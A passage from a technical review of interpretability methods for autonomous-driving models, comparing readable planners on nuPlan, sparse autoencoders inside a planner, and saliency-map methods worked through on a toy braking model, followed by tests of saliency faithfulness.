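The size of the benefit is uncertain. TCP's developers reported a leaderboard score of 69, another group that rebuilt the model got 48, and Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's rebuild got 58.6. A gain of 12 points is smaller than this 21-point spread between versions of the same baseline. The paper's supplement lists driving scores for six strengths of the new term, which vary erratically between 42.9 and 60.4. Four of the six are below the unmodified model's 53.1. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn chose the strength that scored best on the LAV routes, which they also used to report results.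 The gain did hold on the secret leaderboard routes, which are a better check.

I would be more sceptical about whether the model became easier to understand.

 

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared the models' saliency maps with boxes drawn around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one simulated town, the maps' coverage of the boxes' area rose from 9% to 30%, but the share of the highlighted area inside a box stayed at 2%. If both figures are right, the highlighted area must have roughly tripled. Its overlap with the road surface also grew, from 0.01 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A map that highlights three times as much of the scene covers more pedestrians, but it doesn't help a person tell which of them mattered. The experiment gives fair evidence that spreading features out can improve driving, but little evidence that it helps people understand the model.

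### Readable planners on nuPlan

Replacing a learned planner with written rules is a much bigger change, and in 2023 it won a competition. nuPlan is a planning benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It gives planners a detailed map and the true positions of other road users, so it tests planning without detection. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built on the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule more than twenty years old for following the car in front:

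acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the acceleration limit, v the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the safety margin. A person can check why the car sped up by working through the formula. For example, with δ set to 4, a car at half its target speed, with a gap of twice the safety margin, accelerates at 69% of its limit.

Their planner, PDM-Closed, is the Predictive Driver Model that the EPDMS is named after. It generates 15 candidate trajectories by applying the old driver model at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, then simulates each for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps a constant velocity. If even the best trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 in closed-loop tests with reactive traffic. The best learned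 planner they tested scored 72, and the old driver model on its own scored 77.

Dauner and colleagues won the challenge, ahead of 24 other teams, with a hybrid planner. The challenge also rewarded open-loop accuracy, at which PDM-Closed was poor, so they added a network that adjusted its trajectory beyond the first two seconds. The simulated car's controller used only the first two seconds, so the rules alone determined how the car drove. In their tests, planners that predicted the human's path best tended to drive worst, which is another reason to be cautious about judging driving ability from Kim and Canny's steering errors.

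The rule-based planners had advantages that a car on the road would not have. They worked from perfect detections, and PDM-Closed chose its trajectories with a scoring function closely modelled on the benchmark's own. PDM-Closed never changed lanes.

Learned planners have since caught up. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network by reinforcement learning alone, with no human driving to imitate, in simulated traffic that included copies of the network. It scores 94.19 on Val14 with reactive traffic, practically tied with the hybrid in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), which scores 94.18. The hybrid scores 95.56 when the traffic only replays its recorded movements. The table also includes results on InterPlan, which alters nuPlan scenes to include rare situations such as crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. SPDM is a version of PDM-Closed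 with more candidate trajectories.

| Planner | Kind | Val14, reactive | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDrive | Imitation learning | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 candidates | Rules | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | Rules | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| Mosaic | Rules and learning | 94.2 | 54.1 |
| TerraZero | Reinforcement learning | 94.2 | 70.9 |

The 2023 result now seems to show that rules beat imitation learning, but not learning in general. Planners that use only rules trail the leaders by about two points on ordinary scenarios and seven on rare ones. Getting that close on rare scenarios requires a setting that does slightly worse on ordinary ones. Imitation learning is also improving. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) averages 85.6 over six nuPlan tests, against 84.5 for PDM-Closed.

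Mosaic is the more interesting of the two leaders for interpretability. At each step, PDM-Closed and a version of FlowDrive with added rules each propose a trajectory. A readable check rejects any proposal that would cause a collision within two seconds. If both pass, a readable score chooses between them, and if the check rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop. Each planner alone caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios. Together they caused 16, but 40 when Le Large and colleagues removed the check. Some of the improvement comes from harder emergency braking, but the check clearly helped.

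Mosaic's log shows why it chose one trajectory over another. As with Waymo's checking layer, the log doesn't show why the learned planner proposed the trajectories it did. According to the published figures, Mosaic used the learned planner's proposals in about 71% of steps, mostly because it is designed to favor them in ties.

The main objection to all the nuPlan results remains that the planners were given perfect detections. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) removed that advantage by using the perception of UniAD, a 2023 end-to-end model that outputs detected objects, forecasts and road areas on the way to a trajectory. Look kept UniAD's perception fixed, replaced only its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners, and ran them closed-loop in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. Nine of the sixteen beat the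 learned planner and seven did worse. The best one, which searches for a drivable path around obstacles and then optimizes the motion along it, raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 without any tuning on that simulator.

The results of replacing UniAD's planner with a textbook one directly support putting a readable planner behind a neural detector, though they come from a single end-to-end model. The swap also helped with diagnosis. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the best textbook planner completed the route from the same detections, so UniAD's planner was at fault. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steer towards it, because UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn. A stronger learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

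### A sparse autoencoder inside a planner

A sparse autoencoder is meant to make a planner's internal activity readable without changing the planner's design. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) worked mainly with GTRS, a planner that rates a large set of candidate trajectories. GTRS has a separate output, called a head, for each part of the driving score, such as collisions or traffic lights. They inserted the autoencoder just before these heads. It approximates the layer's activity x as Dz, where z holds the feature strengths and each column of D is one feature's direction. The heads receive this approximation instead of x, so any error in it can change the choice of trajectory.

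Without an autoencoder, the planner's EPDMS was 0.524 (on a scale of 0 to 1). It fell to 0.496 with the autoencoder the researchers chose, which has 256 features and allows 64 to be active at once, even though the rebuilt activity captured 99.5% of the variance in the original. With a larger autoencoder, which has 1,024 features and allows 128 to be active, the planner scored 0.552. The researchers preferred the smaller one because it encoded the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command more cleanly. The single feature that most closely followed each quantity had an average correlation with it of 0.85 in the smaller autoencoder and 0.76 in the larger. A simple predictor using all the features at once could recover these quantities almost equally well from either autoencoder, so the larger one had kept the information but spread it over more features.

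Oddly, an approximate copy of the activity produced better driving than the original. Scores ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across autoencoders of the same basic type, and more accurate copies did not consistently score higher. Motzkus and Bernhard give one score per autoencoder, with no margin of error. The loss of 0.028 may therefore be due more to this particular autoencoder than to reading a planner's features in general.

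As a counterfactual test of what the features do, they replaced one feature's activity with its average over the data and measured how much each head's output changed. Features that respond to a car ahead influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights. That head probably learned to use the car as a clue because a close or stationary car ahead often means a junction with a light. If it treats a moving car ahead as evidence of a green light, it could rate following a driver through a red light as acceptable. The benchmark would hardly reveal this, since the planner already scored 0.999 for traffic lights. The finding rests on only ten strongly activating examples per feature, but it is the kind of hidden dependence that people hope interpretability will uncover.

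Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve the planner by setting three features to zero in every scene. One had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two were closely correlated with it.

| Part of the score | With autoencoder | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Ego progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
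| Drivable area compliance | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction compliance | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The new score is also 0.069 above that of the planner with no autoencoder. The formula for EPDMS explains how the total could rise while the car made about a sixth less progress. Progress is only one of the weighted parts, so losing 0.10 costs at most 0.03, while the product of the four multipliers' averages went up from about 0.61 to 0.82. (The benchmark multiplies scene by scene, so this is only approximate.)

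The planner became more cautious, and it isn't clear that the features were faulty. Motzkus and Bernhard don't compare the result with switching off three other features or with favouring slower trajectories. They also don't say what the three features respond to. They chose the features by their measured influence, so the improvement didn't depend on anyone understanding a concept.

The paper reports the new scores on "the NAVSIM evaluation dataset" and does not describe a separate set of scenes for choosing the features. The researchers did hold out whole drives to test how well the features predict speed and direction. Unless they also chose the features on separate scenes, some of the gain may come from picking features that happened to hurt performance on those particular scenes. Testing on new scenes would show whether it does.

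### Which forms were free, and against which models

Of the additions covered here, only the attention layer caused almost no loss in performance, and only on steering error. The chosen autoencoder lowered EPDMS by 0.028, and its score was 0.056 below that of the larger autoencoder, which was harder to read. Planning by rules alone lowers performance a little on ordinary nuPlan scenarios and more on rare ones. The best evidence that readability can help comes from Mosaic's collision check and Look's planner swap, where the readable part makes the decision itself. Switching off features and spreading them out both raised driving scores, but neither experiment linked the gain to better human understanding.

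Few of these comparisons used the strongest models available. Kim and Canny's network was small even for its time, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's baseline scored well below its published version, and UniAD was three years old when Look tested it. GTRS is more recent. Its paper, *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025), reports 45.3 for the best single model on navhard, the benchmark's harder split, and a combination of six models won a challenge. On the easier navtest split, *PlanWAM* (2026) now reaches 90.9. Motzkus and Bernhard don't name their split, so their 0.524 can't be compared with either figure. Only the nuPlan comparison includes the current leaders, and it leaves out the cameras. None of these experiments measured how much interpretability would reduce the performance of a system like Waymo's or Tesla's.

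## How a saliency map is computed

Engineers can also compute a saliency map for a driving model after training, without changing the model. The map scores influence, but each family of methods measures a different kind of influence. Two methods can therefore give completely different maps for the same decision without either being wrong.

A braking model with two inputs is enough to show this. Let p be the evidence for a pedestrian in the road and b the evidence for brake lights on the car ahead, each from 0 (none) to 1 (certain). The model brakes with strength

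f(p, b) = min(1, p + b)

where 1 is full braking. Either cue alone is enough, and a second adds nothing because the brakes are already fully on. Suppose both are present, so p = b = 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use the same function, with abstract inputs, to show where simple methods fail. In a real driving model the inputs are pixel values, written x_i below.

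### Gradients

The oldest of these scores is the size of the gradient:

score_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

An engineer runs the model on the image, then applies the chain rule backwards from the output to compute a gradient for each pixel. This takes one backward pass, the same operation that training uses. If a pixel's gradient is 3, raising its value by 0.01 would raise the output by about 0.03.

In the braking model, p + b is 2, twice what full braking needs. A tiny change in either cue leaves the braking at 1, so the gradient is 0 for both the pedestrian and the lights. If the evidence were weaker, say 0.4 for each, both gradients would be 1. The map therefore highlights the cues only when together they are too weak to cause full braking. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this as a basic defect and report that it makes gradient maps highlight irrelevant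 features.

A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, as one multiplies a coefficient by its variable in a linear model. This doesn't help here, since a gradient of 0 times a pixel value of 1 is still 0. The score can also jump. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that outputs nothing until its input reaches 10 and then outputs the excess. When the input rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the score jumps from 0 to 10.01, although the unit's output rises by only 0.01. On video, such a map could flicker while the steering hardly changes.

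### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by averaging gradients over a range of inputs. They choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, and move in a straight line from it to the real input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a black image as the baseline, the engineer fades the photograph in from black, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies by how far each pixel has moved. The scores obey a rule called completeness:

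Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

*Completeness* puts the scores in the same unit as the model's braking output. A score of 0.2 means a contribution of 0.2 to braking, and a negative score counts against braking. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes this point about size and sign in general terms.

In the braking model with a baseline of zero, both cues equal α along the line, so braking is min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5, so the pedestrian and the lights each score 0.5. The scores add up to the full change in braking, from 0 to 1.

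A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise checking the total of the scores. With only five steps in the braking model, the gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three. Each cue then scores 0.4, for a total of 0.8, which shows that five steps are too few.

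The straight line is one of many possible paths, and the scores depend on which path is used. If the pedestrian fades in completely before the lights do, she scores 1 and they score 0. If the lights fade in first, the scores are reversed. Completeness holds either way. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. Averaging over several paths can also treat such inputs equally. The Shapley value, from economics, averages over every order in which the inputs could switch on, and here it also gives 0.5 and 0.5. But for a function that outputs the smaller of two signals, with the signals at 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller signal, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

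The baseline matters more in practice. Suppose the baseline is the same street without the pedestrian (p = 0, b = 1). The car brakes fully in both cases, and both scores are 0. These scores are correct for this baseline, just as 0.5 and 0.5 were correct when the baseline was an empty street.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition, because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is near zero. A black image works less well for driving, because a planner shown one still outputs a trajectory, and no particular trajectory is a natural zero. The factor (x_i − x′_i) is also zero for any pixel that is already black. A pedestrian's black coat would therefore receive zero attribution however much the model relied on it, and the brighter pixels around it would receive the attribution instead.

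### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that scores locations in a network's feature maps instead of pixels. It uses the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that slide small filters across the image. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) gives the usual reason for this choice, which is that the layer offers the best compromise between meaningful features and knowledge of where they are. With A^k_ij for the activity of map k at location (i, j), and Z for the number of locations,

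w_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij

map_ij = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A^k_ij)

The engineer averages the gradient over each feature map to get that map's weight, then adds up the weighted maps. The engineer then sets negative values in the sum to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM has the same limitation as the plain gradient. If the braking model had one feature map for pedestrians and one for brake lights, both gradients would be zero, so both weights would be zero and the saliency map would be blank.

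Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so a pedestrian on the far pavement and one in the lane get the same score if they activate the same feature map equally, even if only the one in the lane affects the braking. This is less of a problem for classifiers, since an object's class doesn't depend on where it is in the image. Grad-CAM also removes negative values, which leaves only the evidence for a higher output. If negative steering angles mean left, the saliency map shows only the evidence for turning right, and an engineer has to repeat the calculation with the sign reversed to see the evidence for turning left.

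The result can also be very coarse. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes a steering network whose last convolutional layer reduces an image of 640 by 135 pixels to one row of 17 locations. On that network, Grad-CAM could distinguish left from right but not top from bottom, so on a flat road it could not distinguish near from far.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

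Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here a_i is the activity of unit i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j, and z_j is the total input to unit j, including its bias, a constant added to the inputs. If unit j has a bias of zero and receives 3 from one unit and 1 from another, they get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. Programmers usually add a small number to z_j to avoid dividing by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what goes to the biases and the small number.

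*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that this rule reduces to gradient times input in networks built from straight-line pieces, which include most of the networks discussed here. Both cues in the braking model therefore score 0, and a bias receives all the relevance.

Some versions leave the biases out of z_j, so that more of the relevance reaches the inputs. The answer can then depend on how the network is wired. With ReLU(s) meaning s if s is positive and 0 otherwise, here are two networks that brake identically:

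Network A: 1 − ReLU(1 − p − b)

Network B: ReLU(p + b) − ReLU(p + b − 1)

In network A the only unit outputs 0, so no relevance passes through it and both cues score 0. In network B the two units output 2 and 1 and receive relevance of 2 and −1. Each unit splits its relevance equally between the two cues, so each cue scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same outputs for every input always get the same scores. Training can end at either network by chance, and they use a similar pair to show that LRP violates this requirement. The requirement is reasonable for an accident investigator, who wants to know what the car would have done in other circumstances. It is less obviously right for an engineer debugging the network, who is trying to understand its internal workings.

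Shrikumar and colleagues propose a related method, DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input backward through the network instead of raw activity. On network A with a reference of zero, it gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 in a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues show that its scores, too, can depend on how the network is wired.

### Masking

Masking methods need no access to the inside of a network. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the change:

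occlusion_i = f(x) − f(x with patch i covered)

Without the pedestrian, braking is min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and without the lights it is also 1. Both cues score 0 because either one alone is enough to keep braking at 1. Kim and Canny's blob-by-blob test of their attention maps was a form of occlusion, so it has the same weakness.

The opposite test covers everything except one patch. The pedestrian alone produces full braking and so do the lights alone, so both score 1.

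RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, covers random parts of the image many times. With N masks M_n, where M_n(i) is 1 if pixel i stays visible and 0 if not, and q for the average share of the image left visible,

RISE_i = (1/(N·q)) · Σ_n f(x with mask M_n) · M_n(i)

The saliency score of pixel i is approximately the average output over the masks that leave it visible. With two cues, the pedestrian and the lights, there are four equally likely masks. The output is 0 when both cues are hidden and 1, meaning full braking, when either is visible, so each cue scores 1.

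If the scene also contains a tree that has no effect on the braking, the average output with the tree visible is 0.75, so RISE gives the tree a score of 0.75. Other methods would give it 0, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* calls this property "dummy". RISE scores only make sense relative to one another, or after subtracting the overall average, which leaves 0.25 for each cue and 0 for the tree.

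Every mask requires another run of the model, so these methods are slow. They also need a replacement for the hidden pixels. Black, grey, a blur and a plausible patch of empty road each represent "absent" differently, so choosing a baseline is a problem here too.

### Why the answers can all be right

| Method | The question it answers | Pedestrian | Brake lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast would braking change if the evidence for this cue changed very slightly? | 0 | 0 |
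| Grad-CAM | Where do features respond that would, on average, raise braking if they responded slightly more? | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | How much weaker would braking be if this cue vanished and the other stayed? | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping one cue | How hard would the car brake for this cue alone? | 1 | 1 |
| RISE | How hard does the car brake on average when this cue is visible and the other is hidden half the time? | 1 | 1 |
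| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | What share of the braking does this cue get if both fade in together from nothing? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP | How much of the output can we trace to this cue through this network's own sums? | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 |

These scores are consistent because they all describe the same model, which brakes fully if either cue is present and doesn't brake if both are absent. With both cues present, the gradient is 0 because the model has more evidence than it needs, so a small change in either cue doesn't affect braking. Occlusion gives 0 because the remaining cue is enough for full braking. Keeping only one cue gives 1 for the same reason. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 because it divides one unit of braking equally between the two cues.

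People make mistakes when they take a score to measure something it does not. The zeros from occlusion do not mean that the pedestrian was irrelevant, since removing both cues would release the brakes completely. A score of 0.5 does not mean that removing her would halve the braking. To find out whether the car would have stopped for the pedestrian alone, an investigator needs the test that keeps only one cue.

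Integrated gradients could even mislead that investigator. A different model might brake with strength 0.5p + 0.5b. With both cues present, it also brakes fully, and integrated gradients again assigns 0.5 to each cue. But this car brakes at only half strength for a pedestrian when no car ahead is braking. The maps are therefore identical even though one car is much more dangerous than the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic that a network uses.

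### The PilotNet study

The best-known saliency maps in driving came from a method outside these families. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) wanted to identify the objects PilotNet used to steer, and to compute a map fast enough to display in the moving car.

PilotNet had nine layers. The first normalized the image, the next five were convolutional, and the last three were fully connected, so each unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. The output was 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so driving straight ahead gives 0. The training data paired single frames from a front camera with the human driver's steering. The team added altered frames that simulated a car off-centre or at an angle, paired with the steering that would bring it back.

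To make a map, they averaged all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which left one grid per layer. They enlarged the grid from the last layer to the size of the one before it and multiplied the two, location by location. They enlarged the product in turn and multiplied it by the next grid, and so on back to the image. Finally they rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. In symbols, with Ā_l for the averaged grid of layer l,

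m_5 = Ā_5  m_l = enlarge(m_{l+1}) × Ā_l

The method combines layers because late layers have discarded most irrelevant detail but are coarse, while early layers are sharp but respond to almost everything. A location stays bright in the map only if every layer responded there. In their 2016 paper on the method, Bojarski and colleagues measured 2.0 milliseconds per map on a laptop graphics processor, compared with 24.6 milliseconds for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

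The maps looked sensible. They marked lane lines and the lower edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line at a crosswalk. On a street without lane markings, they marked the parked cars, and elsewhere they marked the grass at the road's edge. One map marked a partly hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the team knew, was not in the training data.

However, the calculation never uses the steering output. It stops at the last convolutional layer and leaves out the three fully connected layers that turn features into steering. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) raises the same objection. Replacing those three layers with ones that ignored the left half of the road would not change the map.

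The 2016 paper defends the method by proving that a pixel's score is proportional to its value times a sum over all paths from that pixel to the last convolutional layer, where each path counts as the product of the activities along it. The paper's own definition of a pixel's contribution also includes the weight of every connection. The paper argues that the difference is small when the filters are small, because there are few paths. But the weights can still differ when there are few paths, and leaving them out means that a connection that suppresses a feature counts the same as one that excites it.

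In *Deep Steering*, Chi and Mu (2017) adapted the method to a network with a memory of earlier frames. They also added each layer's grid to the product instead of only multiplying, so a location can stay bright without a response in every layer. They present the maps as examples and do not test them.

Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the regions marked by their saliency map affected PilotNet's steering. They took the pixels where the map exceeded a threshold and widened these regions by 30 pixels, an amount they chose by experiment. They then shifted only the marked regions, only the background, or the whole image sideways, and fed the result to PilotNet. Across 200 images, they plotted the median change in steering against the size of the shift. Moving the marked regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and almost as much as moving the whole image. Moving the background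 had a much smaller effect.

The shift test provides evidence because it measures how the network responds when the image changes. It also partly fills the gap in the calculation, since the steering output passes through all nine layers. Shifting every marked region at once avoids a weakness of occlusion, where the network can still steer by one lane line when the other is hidden. For typical images of this kind, the test shows that PilotNet's steering depended mostly on something inside the widened regions.

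The test doesn't show how precisely the saliency map locates the important regions. Chi and Mu rebuilt PilotNet with images of 200 by 88 pixels, a size they took from NVIDIA's work. At that size, widening a thin lane line by 30 pixels on each side produces a band almost a third as wide as the image. Bojarski and colleagues don't report how much of the image the marked regions covered. They also don't compare those regions with random regions of equal area or with the output of a simple edge detector, which would also find lane lines. They say they are confident that their method finds the most important regions, but without such a comparison the test cannot show that it finds them better than a cruder method would.

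The test also treats all the marked regions as a group, so if a map marks a lane line, a parked car and a bush, the test can't show whether the network is using only the lane line. A median over 200 images can hide many images where the map was wrong, and the rare failures matter most for safety. Finally, the test covers only steering, not what would make a car brake for a pedestrian.

### From one number to a trajectory

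PilotNet took images from one camera and output a single number for steering. Current end-to-end models often take images from six or more cameras and output a trajectory of perhaps dozens of positions. A gradient describes the change in one number, so someone must first reduce the trajectory to a single number. That number could reasonably be the sideways position at the end or the speed after two seconds, and the two choices would produce different maps.

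*TuringPAI* (2026) is a report by the Chinese carmaker XPeng on a model it plans to put in its cars. XPeng used integrated gradients to compute saliency maps over seven cameras for a planned trajectory of 72 points. The maps highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near a crossing. But XPeng's account of the analysis omits how it reduced the 72 points to one number and which baseline it used. Readers can see that the highlighted objects are plausible, but can't tell exactly what the maps measure.

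In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how far the trajectory moves from the original when they mask parts of the images. Gradients would be useless for this because the distance is at its minimum of zero when nothing is masked, so the gradient of the squared distance is zero for every pixel.

They first cut all six images into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and pool the patches into one set, V. Pooling matters because a pedestrian may appear in two cameras whose views overlap, and covering her in only one would leave the other to make up for it. Let ŷ be the original trajectory and ŷ(S) the trajectory when only the patches in S are visible. They give each set of patches two scores:

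sufficiency(S) = −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖

necessity(S) = ‖ŷ(V without S) − ŷ‖

Sufficiency is 0 if the chosen patches alone reproduce the trajectory, and negative otherwise. Necessity is large if the trajectory changes a lot when they are missing. The overall score is a weighted sum:

F(S) = λ_suf · sufficiency(S) + λ_nec · necessity(S)

In the braking model, where the "trajectory" is just the braking strength, the pedestrian alone has perfect sufficiency (0) and no necessity (0). The pedestrian and the lights together have a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1. Scoring sets of cues therefore shows that the two matter jointly, which occluding one cue at a time cannot show. Yang and colleagues warn that patches with high sufficiency and low necessity may only be redundant background. The pedestrian here also has high sufficiency and low necessity, so the warning isn't a reason to dismiss such patches.

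A search assigns a score to each patch. It starts with no patches and repeatedly adds the one that raises F the most, and each patch's score is the amount by which it raised F. In the braking model, F starts at −λ_suf, rises to 0 when the first cue is added and rises to λ_nec when the second is added, so the first cue scores λ_suf and the second scores λ_nec. If the two weights differ, interchangeable cues get different scores, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which cue gets which score. The paper doesn't state the weights or the value that replaces hidden pixels, so a reader cannot tell how much either affects the maps.

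Like the displacement errors used in open-loop testing, this distance doesn't distinguish changes that make the plan safer from changes that make it more dangerous. The maps therefore show which patches keep the trajectory from changing, but not whether those patches made it safe. To find out why the car slowed down, one could run the same search but measure the change in speed instead.

Finding the best set exactly is impractical, so Yang and colleagues rank groups of neighbouring patches first and then the patches within each group. On UniAD, the end-to-end model whose planner Look replaced, one map takes about 21 minutes, compared with 26 for RISE and 106 for a search that skips the grouping. That is fast enough for investigating a crash afterwards. Yang and colleagues also use the maps to predict planning errors, but the maps take too long to compute to warn a car before its next plan.

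## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the model

Researchers cannot check a saliency map against correct answers because they do not know which pixels mattered to the model. If they did, they would not need the map, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers instead test for properties that a faithful map should have. For example, the map should change when the network changes, and covering the parts it marks should change the output.

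Comparing a saliency map with what a person would have marked measures whether the map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Saliency-R1* for a vision-language model that answers questions about images. In training, they reward the model when more of its saliency falls inside boxes that people drew around the relevant objects, and they treat a high share as a sign of faithful reasoning. But if a model brakes for hazard lights and people boxed something else, a faithful map would get a low score. Gong and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, which do examine the model.

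### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known test. An engineer computes a map for a trained network, replaces the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computes the map again. The engineer repeats this for each earlier layer in turn, until all the learned weights have been replaced. If the last map still looks like the first, the map did not depend on what the network had learned.

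In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. If a method gives similar maps for this network and for a properly trained one, its maps do not explain how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so an engineer looking only at the picture could have missed that the signs of the scores had almost immediately lost their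 relation to the original ones.

PilotNet's saliency maps would fail the first steps of this test because their calculation leaves out the three layers nearest the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to object detectors like those in modular pipelines.

Later work disputes how much engineers can learn about a method from the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images influenced the results. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a map might highlight it for a random network as well as for a trained one. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked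 only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so it now passed the test, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the model, but they suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the top-down randomization test favors noisy saliency maps. A common similarity measure depends on how closely two maps vary together, so a method that produces new random noise each time gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

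Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to persist. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula implies that random weights in the next layer give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its original structure, but the test may give a better score to a method that loses all of it.

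In experiments by Binder and colleagues on 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on randomisation tests, but they were much better than gradients or integrated gradients at finding regions whose removal lowered the network's score. Binder and colleagues conclude that engineers should use randomisation only as a yes-or-no check on whether the map responds to the weights at all. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, produces maps that respond to the weights.

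### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests leave the network alone and change the image. For deletion, an engineer ranks the patches of the image by their saliency, covers the highest-ranked patch, runs the model, covers the next one as well, and continues until the whole image is covered. If the map is good, the output should fall early. Insertion starts from a blank image and uncovers patches in the same order, so the output should rise early. With S_k for the k highest-ranked of K patches, and k running from 0 to K, the scores are averages over all the steps:

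deletion = (1/(K+1)) · Σ_k f(x with S_k covered)

insertion = (1/(K+1)) · Σ_k f(x with only S_k visible)

The braking model from the previous section shows how the two scores differ. It brakes fully if it detects a pedestrian, brake lights or both. Suppose the image has three patches, one with the pedestrian, one with the brake lights and one with an irrelevant tree.

| Ranking in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
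|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, lights, tree | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian, tree, lights | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tree, pedestrian, lights | 0.75 | 0.5 |

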